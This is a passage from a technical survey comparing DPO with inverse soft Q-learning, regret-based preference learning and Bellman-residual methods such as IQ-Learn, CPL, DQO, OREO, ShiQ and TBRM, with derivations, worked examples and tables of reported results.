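The right side is the inverse soft Bellman operator applied to $Q$. For a fixed policy, it pairs each Q-function with exactly one reward, so a search over rewards can become a search over Q-functions. The best policy for a given $Q$ is also known, since it is the softmax of $Q$. With both substitutions, only $Q$ remains:

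$$\max_Q\;\mathbb E_{\rho_E}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]\big)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[V(s_0)],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

The function $\phi(r)$ is the reward minus its penalty. The objective is concave in $Q$, which removes the need for an adversary. (IQ-Learn rewards entropy and has no reference policy, which amounts to a uniform reference up to a constant.)

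The last term comes from a telescoping sum. For any policy, the average of $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ over its discounted steps equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $V$ over starting states. DPO needs deterministic transitions because it telescopes within each response. IQ-Learn can handle random transitions because it telescopes only on average, and the randomness averages out.

The regulariser does more than keep the rewards small. If we leave it out, so that $\phi(r)=r$, and apply the telescoping identity to the expert's own steps, the objective becomes

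$$\mathbb E_{\rho_E}[Q(s,a)-V(s)]=\mathbb E_{\rho_E}[\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)],$$

where $\pi_Q$ is the softmax of $Q$. This is behavioural cloning. The next state has dropped out, so whatever IQ-Learn gains from the Bellman equation must come through the regulariser. The regulariser also settles the free shift in the Q-values. Adding a constant to every Q-value at one state leaves the log-likelihood unchanged but alters the implied rewards, and the penalty prefers some of these to others.

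The choice of regulariser determines how the method measures the distance between expert and learner. A cap on the size of the reward gives the total variation distance, a limit on how sharply the reward can change gives the Wasserstein-1 distance, and a penalty of $r^2/(4\alpha)$ gives the $\chi^2$-divergence. A penalty also biases the fit. For a single choice between two actions, suppose the expert picks the first 73% of the time. The learned policy does the same without a penalty, but picks the first action only 66% of the time with the squared penalty and $\alpha=1$.

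IQ-Learn worked well with very little data. It scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid task after training on one demonstration, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the best earlier method in the comparison. On a one-legged hopper task, the rewards it recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. The theory doesn't guarantee such a close match, because many shaped rewards would explain the same behaviour. Garg and colleagues also warn that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse elsewhere.

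### Inverse Preference Learning

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, applied the same idea to comparisons. Their annotators choose between two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour from longer runs. The Bradley-Terry model needs the total reward of each segment, and (11) supplies it:

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\big]-\sum_{\sigma_2}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\big]\Big).$$

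(Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are segments, and the $\sigma$ on the right is the logistic function.) The DPO derivation makes the same substitution. But segments can start in different states and stop before the task is finished. Even with deterministic transitions and no discount, a segment's total reward is its summed log ratios plus the value of its first state minus the value of its last. These values don't cancel when two segments are compared, so the method has to learn them.

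Training alternates between updating $Q$ to fit the preferences and updating $V$ to match the new $Q$. In the version for KL-penalised problems, the loss for $V$ is the average of $e^z-z-1$, where $z=(Q-V)/\alpha$ and $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$. The derivative of this loss is zero when the average of $e^z$ is 1, which makes $V$ the log-sum-exp in the definition of the soft value. The method can therefore estimate $V$ from sampled actions without summing over all actions.

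A regulariser is necessary here too. If every reward rises by 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, preferences between segments of equal length stay the same, but every Q-value rises by 1. Nothing in the preference loss stops this from happening repeatedly. Hejna and Sadigh therefore penalise the squared implied reward. Without the penalty, the score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on a hopper task and from 57.6 to 13.8 on a task where a robot arm moves a can.

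Their main experiment used eight simulated robot tasks, with 100 or 500 human comparisons for each. The table compares the method with their own implementation of an explicit reward model and with Preference Transformer, a larger reward model from earlier work. The mean is over the eight reported scores.

| Method | Mean score | Average standard deviation across runs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
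| Inverse Preference Learning | 79.2 | 4.8 | 278,537 |
| Explicit reward model | 83.7 | 8.2 | 348,426 |
| Preference Transformer | 79.2 | 9.1 | 2,942,218 |

Hejna and Sadigh report that their method did as well as or better than the explicit reward model on six of the eight tasks, but that count includes near ties, and the method's score was strictly higher on only two. Most of the gap in the mean score comes from one hopper task, where the method scored 74.5 and the explicit reward model scored 103.0. The results support the claim that a separate reward network is unnecessary, and the method's lower variance is an advantage, but they do not show that it learns better policies. They are also weak evidence about soft values, because these runs used implicit Q-learning, which estimates $V$ with a different formula.

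An appendix derives DPO as the case where each segment is a single action and both segments start from the same state. There is no next state in this case, so the Q-value equals the reward, and the normaliser cancels as in the 2023 derivation.

### Comparing regret

Hejna and Sadigh kept the usual assumption that people compare summed rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) question this assumption for segments. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, and two segments end before it gets there. In one, the robot moves toward the goal, and in the other it moves away. Both have a summed reward of zero, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, but most people would prefer the first.

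*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people compare segments by regret, or how far each segment's decisions fall short of optimal ones. The paper reports that this model describes a set of collected human preferences better than summed reward does. It also proves that regret-based preferences can identify the reward in a sense that preferences based on summed reward cannot.

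The regret of a segment is the negative of its summed optimal advantages. Hejna and colleagues use the soft advantage, which for a problem with an entropy bonus is simply $\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. The preference model therefore already contains the optimal policy. Their loss, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), replaces this policy with the one in training:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CPL}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big],$$

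where $\sigma^+$ is the preferred segment. No reward appears, so there is no Bellman equation to rearrange and no value to cancel. Segments can begin and end anywhere. Transitions can be random, because an advantage already averages over what might happen next. In the earlier two-token example, an annotator who compared the unfinished responses A and B by regret would prefer A 61% of the time, and their log ratios imply exactly this.

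This requires a stronger assumption about the annotators. They have to judge how well the best continuation of each segment would go, and the loss has to use the same discount as they do. CPL's main experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks, and a trained model generated the preference labels according to regret, so they don't test whether people judge this way. With 20,000 segments and one comparison per segment, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. In the version with camera images, training took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for a method that learns a reward and then a policy.

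Results were mixed on four tasks with human labels. On one hopper task, CPL scored 109.1 and the same reward-learning method scored 88.6, but on a walking task CPL scored 48.3 and the other method scored 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels for the walking task did not follow regret, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

Replacing the entropy bonus in CPL with a KL penalty turns each log-probability into a log ratio to a reference policy. With no discount, and with complete responses to one prompt as the segments, the resulting loss is exactly the token-level DPO loss. Hejna and colleagues prove the narrower result that the one-step case gives DPO, and describe the KL version as a multi-step generalisation of DPO. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the KL version.

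The same loss therefore follows whether we assume that annotators compare summed reward or regret. For complete responses with deterministic transitions, the two assumptions also predict the same choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that regret then equals a constant for the starting state minus the summed reward. So we can't tell from an ordinary DPO dataset which of the two its annotators were comparing. Comparisons of unfinished responses, or of conversations with random replies, could distinguish them.

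CPL's loss can have many minimisers when data are limited. Suppose annotators compare only the first two of three actions and prefer each equally often. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 then fit the comparisons as well as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Hejna and colleagues add a regulariser that gives the rejected segment a smaller weight, which favours actions that appear in the data. The DPO loss has the same ambiguity, because the reference policy changes the meaning of the log ratio without adding a penalty for moving away from the reference. With a uniform reference policy, for example, the two sets of probabilities have equal loss.

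### Using an advantage as a reward

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, start from demonstrations and train a policy $q$ by behavioural cloning. They then ask for which reward this policy would be optimal. With a prior policy $p$ in the role of the reference, the inverted Bellman equation gives

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a].$$

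The value terms are potential-based shaping, so they can be dropped, leaving the log ratio as the reward. This reward is called "coherent" because the cloned policy is optimal for it. The algorithm keeps the reward fixed and improves the policy with reinforcement learning. This requires $q$ to revert to $p$ in unfamiliar situations, so that the reward there is zero. The expert's actions in familiar situations earn a positive reward, which gives the learner a reason to return to those situations. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to fine-tuning larger pretrained models.

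If the second stage uses the same prior and temperature as the first, the penalised objective at each state reduces to $-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$, which is maximised at $\pi = q$, so exact reinforcement learning would change nothing. Watson and colleagues change the problem by allowing a different temperature in the second stage and letting the cloned policy serve as the new reference. The same calculation applies to DPO. If someone used its log ratio as the reward for an RLHF run with the same $\beta$ and reference, the best possible result would be the DPO model they started with.

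Knox and colleagues study what happens when people mistake an advantage for a reward. If preferences follow regret but the algorithm assumes they follow summed reward, the "reward" it learns is an estimate of the optimal advantage. Using the exact optimal advantage as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because its maximum is zero in every state. An agent can then act optimally by taking the action with the highest immediate reward, so it doesn't need a full reinforcement-learning algorithm.

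Estimation errors are more dangerous. When all segments have equal length, the preferences don't determine a constant added to every step. In a task where the agent can walk in a circle, a constant that is slightly too high makes circling forever look worthwhile, and one that is too low makes the agent end the task as soon as it can. Knox and colleagues compared this use of the estimate with taking the action that has the highest estimated advantage, in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of the task reduced the error but did not remove it.

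Text has no loops, because every token lengthens the prefix, but it has a similar problem with length. If a learned token reward were 0.01 too high everywhere, a policy could gain 1 in reward by writing 100 extra tokens. This particular error can't occur in DPO, because raising all the log ratios at a prefix would make the next-token probabilities sum to more than 1.

The log ratio is still a poor reward for a changed task. Suppose a new rule ended every response in the two-token example after its first token. A and B would both earn zero under the original reward. The log ratios would still be 0.194 for A and −0.240 for B, because they include the value of continuations that can no longer happen.

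Knox and colleagues also reinterpret chat-model training. Standard RLHF optimises each message as if the conversation ended there. They argue that if annotators judge messages by regret, the learned score is an advantage that already accounts for later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring message each time is correct. They apply this argument to whole messages and take no position on treating tokens as actions.

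### The methods side by side

The table sets the four methods beside DPO. The column for the coherent reward describes Watson and colleagues' algorithm.

| | IQ-Learn | Inverse Preference Learning | CPL | Coherent reward | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Demonstrations | Compared segments | Compared segments | Demonstrations | Compared complete responses to one prompt |
| Discount | Below 1 | Below 1 | Must match the annotators' | Below 1 | None |
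| Dynamics | Can be random | Can be random | Can be random | Can be random | Deterministic |
| Separate Q network | Yes | Yes, usually with a value network | No | Only for the later reinforcement learning | No |
| Regulariser | Penalty on the implied reward | Squared penalty on the implied reward | Optional, a smaller weight on the rejected segment | Policy falls back to the prior in unfamiliar states | None in the loss |
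| What cancels | Later values, on average | Nothing in general | Nothing needs to | Nothing, but it drops the values as shaping | All values, within each pair |

### Whether DPO is inverse Q-learning

There is a good case for the label. Inverse Preference Learning reduces to DPO if we remove the discount and the regulariser, compare complete responses to one prompt, and compute $V$ exactly from $Q$ with the log-sum-exp over tokens instead of training a separate network for it. The summed reward of each response is then its total log ratio plus $V(x)$, and $V(x)$ cancels in the comparison, leaving the DPO loss. In this sense DPO fits a Q-function to human judgements, with the language model's logits as its parameters. Hejna and Sadigh describe the single-action version of this reduction. The DPO loss is compatible with both the bandit and token-level views. Wu and colleagues' statement that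 DPO "has the bandit assumption" and cannot consider multi-step reasoning describes the 2023 derivation.

The 2024 abstract also says that the algorithm "satisfies the Bellman equation". This is true even of an untrained model, as is the claim that a language model is always an optimal soft Q-function. CPL has the same property. Hejna and colleagues prove that it always learns the optimal policy for some reward, no matter how little preference data it has. IQ-Learn also satisfies the equation at every step of training, so this is not a weakness specific to DPO.

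A more serious objection is that DPO makes no Bellman backup. In ordinary Q-learning, a backup moves the estimate for one state toward the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so information about later steps reaches earlier ones. The losses of IQ-Learn and Inverse Preference Learning contain the next state's value, and with their regularisers, that value affects what the model learns. In DPO, these values cancel before training starts.

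The two-token example shows the difference. Suppose annotators compare only AA with AB and BA with BB, with unlimited labels. As before, a DPO model with separate parameters for each prefix learns the second tokens correctly but starts with A only half the time, while the optimal policy does so 61% of the time. Inverse Preference Learning can be applied to the same data with exact soft values, no discount and a very weak squared penalty. Because of the penalty, it learns the smallest rewards that fit the data, which are 1 and −1 for the second token after A and zero everywhere else. The soft value of A is then $\log(\tfrac12e^{1}+\tfrac12e^{-1})\approx0.434$, and that of B is zero. The Bellman equation carries this difference back to the first token, so the policy starts with A 61% of the time.

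That answer is correct only because the rewards after A and after B happen to have the same average. If BA and BB both had a reward of 3, the comparisons would be the same, and the method would still choose A 61% of the time. But the true soft values would be 1.434 for A, as before, and 3 for B, so the optimal policy would start with A only 17% of the time. The backup lets the method update the first token's probability, but the update depends on a reward level set by the regulariser, not by the comparisons. DPO doesn't set a reward level, and it leaves the first token's probability unchanged.

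"Inverse" therefore fairly describes how DPO relates a policy to a reward. "Q-learning" is less accurate, because the loss determines at most the advantage $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ and never uses the value of a later prefix as a training target. Rafailov and colleagues also give a description that fits the loss better, in which DPO restricts the learned reward to optimal advantage functions and "does not train a policy to maximize reward". "General" is the hardest word to defend, since the other methods in the table allow random transitions and DPO does not.

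## Methods that train language models with an explicit Bellman loss

The DPO loss does not include the value of a prefix, because the values cancel within each pair. Several methods from 2024 and 2025 keep the value in the loss. They take a response with a known reward, measure how far the model is from satisfying the soft Bellman equation on that response, and train the model to reduce the error. These methods can learn from unpaired responses but, unlike DPO, they need an estimate of the soft value.

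### Path consistency learning

The approach comes from path consistency learning (PCL), which Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed for general reinforcement learning. For text with a KL penalty, adding up equation (3) from a prefix $s_t$ to the end of the response gives

$$V(s_t)=\sum_{k\ge t}\Big[r(s_k,a_k)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}\Big].\tag{12}$$

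The right side is the same for every continuation. At the prompt of the two-token example, it is 1.240 for all four responses.

PCL trains a policy and a value function together by minimising half the squared difference between the two sides of the identity. It does this for stretches of any length, adding the estimated value of the last state if a stretch stops early. Since the identity holds on every path, old data are as valid as fresh samples. The 2017 version of PCL used an entropy bonus. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a successor, Trust-PCL, used relative entropy (KL divergence), and soft Q-learning is the one-step case of PCL.

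Any language model satisfies the soft Bellman equation for some reward. PCL takes the reward from the data, so the model can violate the equation, and training reduces the size of the violation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* that if a policy and a value function satisfy the one-step equation at every prefix and token, they are the optimal policy and value function.

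### Why DPO needs pairs

Write $\ell_\theta(y)$ for the total log ratio of a response and $\hat V(x)$ for an estimate of the prompt's soft value. The error in (12) at the prompt is then $e(y)=\hat V(x)+\ell_\theta(y)-R(y)$. Subtracting the errors of two responses to the same prompt gives

$$e(y_w)-e(y_l)=\big[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)\big]-\big[R(y_w)-R(y_l)\big].\tag{13}$$

The value estimate has cancelled, and the first bracket is DPO's margin. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes pairwise methods as optimising the difference between two Bellman residuals. It writes the loss as the square of (13), which requires numerical rewards. Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), an earlier method for scored pairs, uses the same loss. DPO has only a label for each pair, so it fits the first bracket to the labels through the Bradley-Terry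 model. If both errors in a pair equal 5, their difference is zero, and neither method corrects them.

With a single response, there is no second response to subtract, so a wrong value estimate distorts the policy. If we fix $\hat V(x)$ at zero in the two-token example, the target probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)}$ add up to 3.456 instead of 1, so no policy can match them. If the four responses are equally common in the data, the policy with the smallest squared error writes AA 38% of the time, compared with 53% for the optimal policy.

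Learning the value creates another problem if the data contain only one response per prompt. A model with a separate value parameter for each prompt can reach zero error by setting $\hat V(x)=R(y)$ and leaving the policy equal to the reference. Learning a policy from "unpaired" data therefore still requires something to compare each response with, either other responses to the same prompt or a value estimate that generalises from other prompts. Every response to a prompt can contribute, even if the prompt has only correct or only wrong answers.

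*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes A*-PO, which first estimates the value offline and then fits the policy by regression on one fresh response per prompt. The methods below learn the value and the policy together.

### DQO and OREO

Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO) comes from Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*. Offline Reasoning Optimization (OREO) comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues. Both train a separate value network $V_\phi$ beside the language model. Let $G_t$ be the right side of (12), computed with the current policy in place of $\pi^*$, and let $\ell_t$ be the term for token $t$ in the total log ratio $\ell_\theta(y)$. In the setting that worked best for DQO, both methods build on the same two squared errors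 at each token:

$$\big(V_\phi(s_t)-G_t\big)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\big(V_\phi(s_t)+\ell_t-r(s_t,a_t)-G_{t+1}\big)^2.$$

The first loss trains the value network and the second trains the policy, with $G_{t+1}$ held fixed. DQO defines its Q-function as $\beta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+V_\phi(s)$, which is $\tilde Q$ in the earlier notation, so the value network supplies the per-prefix shift that DPO leaves undetermined.

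DQO weights each response by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, capped at $e$, because the responses come from the reference policy but the value network should average over the current policy. The weights matter during training but are unnecessary at the exact optimum, where (12) holds on every path. OREO instead adds a KL penalty to stabilise training. This moves the minimum slightly away from $\pi^*$, because the penalty is not zero at $\pi^*$.

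Ji and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each training problem and scored them by their final answers. In their main test, they took a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that they had fine-tuned on long worked solutions and trained it on Olympiad-level problems. DQO raised accuracy on MATH from 58.6% to 74.2%, and on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 14.3% to 25.3%. DPO reached 68.2% on MATH and 17.4% on AIME.

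OREO raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on MATH from 47.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 52.5%, compared with 49.2% for DPO. OREO's value network can also rank unfinished solutions. Keeping its seven highest-ranked candidates after each reasoning step improved accuracy over greedy decoding by a relative 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

Wang and colleagues also compared the value network with the log ratios of the policy, which should agree if the soft Bellman equation holds at every token. In one solution, the wrong step "Betty now has \$50 + \$30 = \$80" lowered the network's value from 0.816 to 0.385, while the log ratios changed much less. In a harder problem, only the value network preferred the correct step. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy's output layer limits what the policy can represent. A simpler explanation is that the policy would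 have to change too much to match the value network. OREO used $\beta=0.03$, so to match the drop of 0.431, the policy would have to make the step about 1.7 million times less likely than the reference does. Brief fine-tuning with an additional KL penalty is unlikely to do that.

### ShiQ

A second large network is expensive, and the language model's logits already have a log-sum-exp at every prefix that could serve as the value. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, make three changes before using logits this way. (The name is short for "shifted Q".)

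The first concerns sampling. If the logits represented $Q$, generating text would require the reference model as well. ShiQ instead starts from $\tilde Q/\beta$, so an ordinary softmax gives the policy.

The second concerns the starting point. Suppose every reward is zero, so that the reference model is already optimal. Its logits will still usually violate the Bellman equation, because pretraining never constrained their level. If both logits are 3 at the prompt and 5 at the next prefix, the log-sum-exps are 3.69 and 5.69. With $\beta=1$, the squared errors are 4 for the first token and 32.4 for the last, and training would change a model that needs no change. Clavier and colleagues remove this error by potential-based shaping, which replaces each quantity with its difference from the reference model:

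$$Q(s,a)=\beta\big[g_\theta(s,a)-g_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big],\qquad V(s)=\beta\big[v_\theta(s)-v_{\text{ref}}(s)\big].$$

Here $g$ is a logit and $v$ is the log-sum-exp of the logits at a prefix. An untrained model now has $Q=V=0$ everywhere, which is correct for zero reward.

The third change speeds up learning from a reward at the end. A one-step loss moves that reward back by only one token per update when each prefix has its own parameters, so a 500-token response needs 500 updates before its first token learns anything. ShiQ applies (12) from every prefix to the end:

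$$\mathcal L_{\text{ShiQ}}=\mathbb E\sum_t\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}\Big[r(s_k,a_k)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}\Big]-\beta\big[v_\theta(s_t)-v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big]\Big)^2.$$

In the main experiments, Clavier and colleagues fine-tuned Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ShiQ reached about the same reward as CoPG, and DPO reached a lower reward. On UltraFeedback, a set of scored chat responses, DPO reached a similar reward to ShiQ but moved much further from the reference policy. The paper presents these results as curves. In the ablations, ShiQ did worse without the starting-point correction, and the one-step version did not propagate the reward well.

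### Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization

Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM), from Yuan, Chen and colleagues, also takes its values from the logits but uses only one equation per response. Up to a constant factor, its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TBRM}}=\mathbb E\big[\big(\beta v_\theta(x)+\ell_\theta(y)-R(y)\big)^2\big].$$

This is the ShiQ loss with only the prompt's term and no correction for the reference logits. Training can match $v_\theta(x)$ to the value by shifting all the logits at the prompt by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged.

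The missing correction may have mattered little in the experiments, which used $\beta=0.002$. If $v_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is 20, the initial error is 0.04 in units of reward, compared with 2 at $\beta=0.1$. But such a small $\beta$ also requires extreme values in the exact solution. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the reference model succeeds half the time, $v_\theta(x)$ would have to be about 499.

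Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 maths problems, sampling new responses at each step. With four responses per prompt, TBRM scored 30.5% on the 2024 AIME and GRPO scored 28.9%. Across six maths benchmarks, TBRM averaged 1.3 points more than GRPO. With one response per prompt, it averaged about one point more than PPO, used a third less memory and ran 1.3 times as fast. These comparisons show that a Bellman loss can compete with standard reinforcement learning, but they do not include DPO.

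The theory allows data from any policy, provided that the model can represent the optimal Q-function and the data cover what candidate policies would do. For general MDPs, the proof measures coverage by how often policies visit each state, which avoids multiplying probability ratios over a whole run. For text, the ratios still multiply, because each prefix contains its entire history. If one policy's token probabilities are 1.1 times another's at each of 500 tokens, it reaches the resulting prefix about $5\times10^{20}$ times as often.

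*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies TBRM to arithmetic, again with one response per prompt and no value network.

| | DPO | DQO and OREO | ShiQ | TBRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value | Cancels | Separate network | Change in the logits' log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp at the prompt |
| Prefixes with an equation | Prompt only | All | All | Prompt only |
| Feedback | Labelled pairs | Scored responses | Scored responses | Scored responses |
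| Responses in the main experiments | Fixed dataset | Fixed dataset | Fixed dataset | Fresh at each step |
| Large models needed | Policy, reference | Policy, reference, value | Policy, reference | Policy, reference |

### Equations at every prefix

Clavier and colleagues prove that, without discounting, a version of ShiQ that keeps only the prompt's equation still has the optimal policy at every minimum, provided the data cover every response the reference can produce. Wang and colleagues' argument that DPO loses credit assignment by applying the identity only to whole responses therefore does not hold at the exact optimum.

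If the model has separate parameters for each prefix, the later equations do not help with incomplete data either, because each new prefix adds an unknown value. Two responses that share a prefix also share all the log ratios and rewards before it, so the prompt's equation already determines the difference between their endings. Any benefit must come from generalisation or easier optimisation. For example, a value network may assign a high value to a promising half-finished solution because it was trained on similar ones.

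Step-level rewards likewise leave each response's total reward and the optimal policy unchanged if they only move reward from the end of a response to earlier tokens, but they can still speed up learning. *Direct Value Optimization* trains on estimated values for whole reasoning steps. Ji and colleagues tried step rewards in DQO by sampling 20 completions from prefixes of wrong solutions and rewarding the steps from which at least one completion succeeded. With Gemma-1.1-it-7B and greedy decoding, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 65.0% on GSM8K and from 24.9% to 25.2% on MATH. These gains are small, and the method gives wrong solutions partial credit, which changes the total rewards and therefore the optimal policy.

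Clavier and colleagues report a larger effect in a five-by-five grid world with a reward of 4 along the way and a reward of 3 at the goal. Only ShiQ consistently collected both rewards. But DPO and CoPG did not receive the intermediate reward as a separate signal, so the experiment tests the combined effect of that information and the loss.

### Conversations and agents

Like multi-turn DPO, these losses can cover several turns. OREO treats the environment's observation as part of the next prefix. Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model makes a series of function calls, and ShiQ achieved a higher reward than multi-turn DPO. However, the test set had only 40 examples, and ShiQ used a reward for each turn while DPO used only a ranking of whole runs. A version of ShiQ with one equation per turn did equally well, so the result doesn't depend on an equation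 at every token.

Scored outcomes help with chance in simple cases. For the earlier choice between a fair gamble and a safe reward of 1.2, a squared loss averages the gamble's outcomes to 1 and finds the correct gap of −0.20, whereas DPO finds −0.16. Clavier and colleagues note that the squared loss also becomes biased when further decisions follow the random reply. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* explains that one-step losses have this difficulty because an unbiased gradient requires two independent next states from the same state and action. A log of past conversations normally contains only one next state for each state and action.

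### Comparisons with DPO

The table gives accuracy on MATH, except in the last row, which gives the success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld household tasks. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model only on its own correct responses.

| Method and model | Start | Rejection sampling | DPO | Bellman loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.6 | 71.4 | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| DQO, Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 17.0 | 21.7 | 23.2 | 24.9 |
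| DQO, Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 53.7 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 59.1 |
| OREO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.5 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| OREO, DeepSeekMath-7B | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 49.2 |
| OREO, MiniCPM-2B (ALFWorld) | 67.2 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 79.1 |

The Bellman loss did best in every row, but with Qwen2-7B-Instruct it beat DPO by less than half a point. With sampled answers on GSM8K, DPO did better on that model, by 85.7% to 85.1%. Rejection sampling beat DPO in two rows, which suggests that DPO was a weak baseline there. DQO also took twice as long as DPO with the Gemma and Qwen2 models, at 8 hours instead of 4 on eight A100 GPUs.

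The methods also had different targets. In the maths data, the correct response wins every pair, but under the Bradley-Terry model a response with a reward of 1 should beat one with a reward of 0 only 73% of the time. The DPO loss therefore keeps widening the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. Clavier and colleagues show the consequence with three actions whose rewards are 2.5, 2 and 1. When the better action always won the comparison, ShiQ converged to the optimal policy and DPO did not. DPO would have had the correct optimum if the labels had been drawn from the Bradley-Terry model.

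Ji and colleagues also tuned DQO more than DPO. They tried five values of $\beta$ for DQO and two for DPO, and trained DQO for up to five epochs, choosing the best checkpoint, but DPO for one. They did give DPO a comparable number of responses. When Wang and colleagues reimplemented DQO with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it scored 49.4% on MATH, only 0.2 points above DPO. This makes the size of DQO's advantage uncertain, but it doesn't refute Ji and colleagues' result, because Wang and colleagues were testing a competing method and did not have the original code.

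Comparisons that keep the scored data and change only the loss are more informative about the effect of token-level equations. DRO (direct reward optimization) uses the unweighted form of DQO's loss and treats the whole response as one action. On MATH, DQO beat DRO by 7.3 points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but by only 0.3 with Gemma and 0.6 with Qwen2. With Gemma, removing the importance weights from DQO's policy loss lowered its GSM8K accuracy by at least 3.8 points, to below both DRO and DPO. The token-level equations alone therefore do not explain DQO's gain with Gemma.

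Wang and colleagues found that OREO did about as well on maths when its policy loss used one Bellman equation per reasoning step as when it used one per token, but worse when it used only the equation at the prompt. Clavier and colleagues found no such drop in single-turn chat. The two studies differ in task, model and value estimate, so comparing them doesn't show which difference made the later equations useful for OREO.

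## How far a trained model is from the assumed optimum

In a trained model, the log ratio at each token differs from the soft advantage by a Bellman error. Preference data constrain only the sum of these errors over a complete response.

### What preferences constrain

The identity that Xie and colleagues give for suboptimal policies takes a few lines to derive. Take any language model $\pi$ with full support, and let $f(s,a)$ be its log ratio plus an arbitrary amount $c(s)$, with $c=0$ for complete responses. The log-sum-exp of $f$ at $s$ is then $V_f(s)=c(s)$, and putting $f$ in place of $Q$ in equation (1) gives back $\pi$. The Bellman error of a token is

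$$\varepsilon(s,a)=f(s,a)-r(s,a)-V_f(sa).$$

Solving for $f$ and subtracting $V_f(s)$ gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V_f(sa)-V_f(s)+\varepsilon(s,a).\tag{14}$$

This is equation (3) with an error term. The values telescope along a response as before, so the total log ratio is $R(y)-V_f(x)$ plus the sum of the errors. In a preference pair, $V_f(x)$ cancels, so DPO's margin is the true reward gap plus the chosen response's total error minus the rejected one's. Xie and colleagues call DPO a form of "implicit $Q^*$-approximation" because, in their view, fitting this margin to the preferences reduces the Bellman errors. But the loss only pushes the two total errors toward each other.

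If the errors summed to the same total for every response to a prompt, each response's log ratio would be its reward minus a constant. Only the optimal policy has this property, so every per-token log ratio would also be correct. The individual errors could still be nonzero, because raising $c$ at one prefix raises the error of the token after it and lowers the error of the token before it by the same amount. These changes cancel in the total and leave the policy unchanged.

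The harmful kind appears when the data contain only some of the responses. In the two-token example, suppose annotators compare only AA with BA and provide unlimited labels. The model has separate logits for each prefix and starts from the reference. Gradient descent updates it in small steps and stops when the model gives AA the correct 73% preference over BA.

| | Reference | DPO on AA against BA | Optimal policy |
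|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with A | 50% | 66% | 61% |
| Writes A after A | 50% | 58% | 88% |
| Writes A after B | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| Probability of AB, the worst response | 25% | 28% | 7% |
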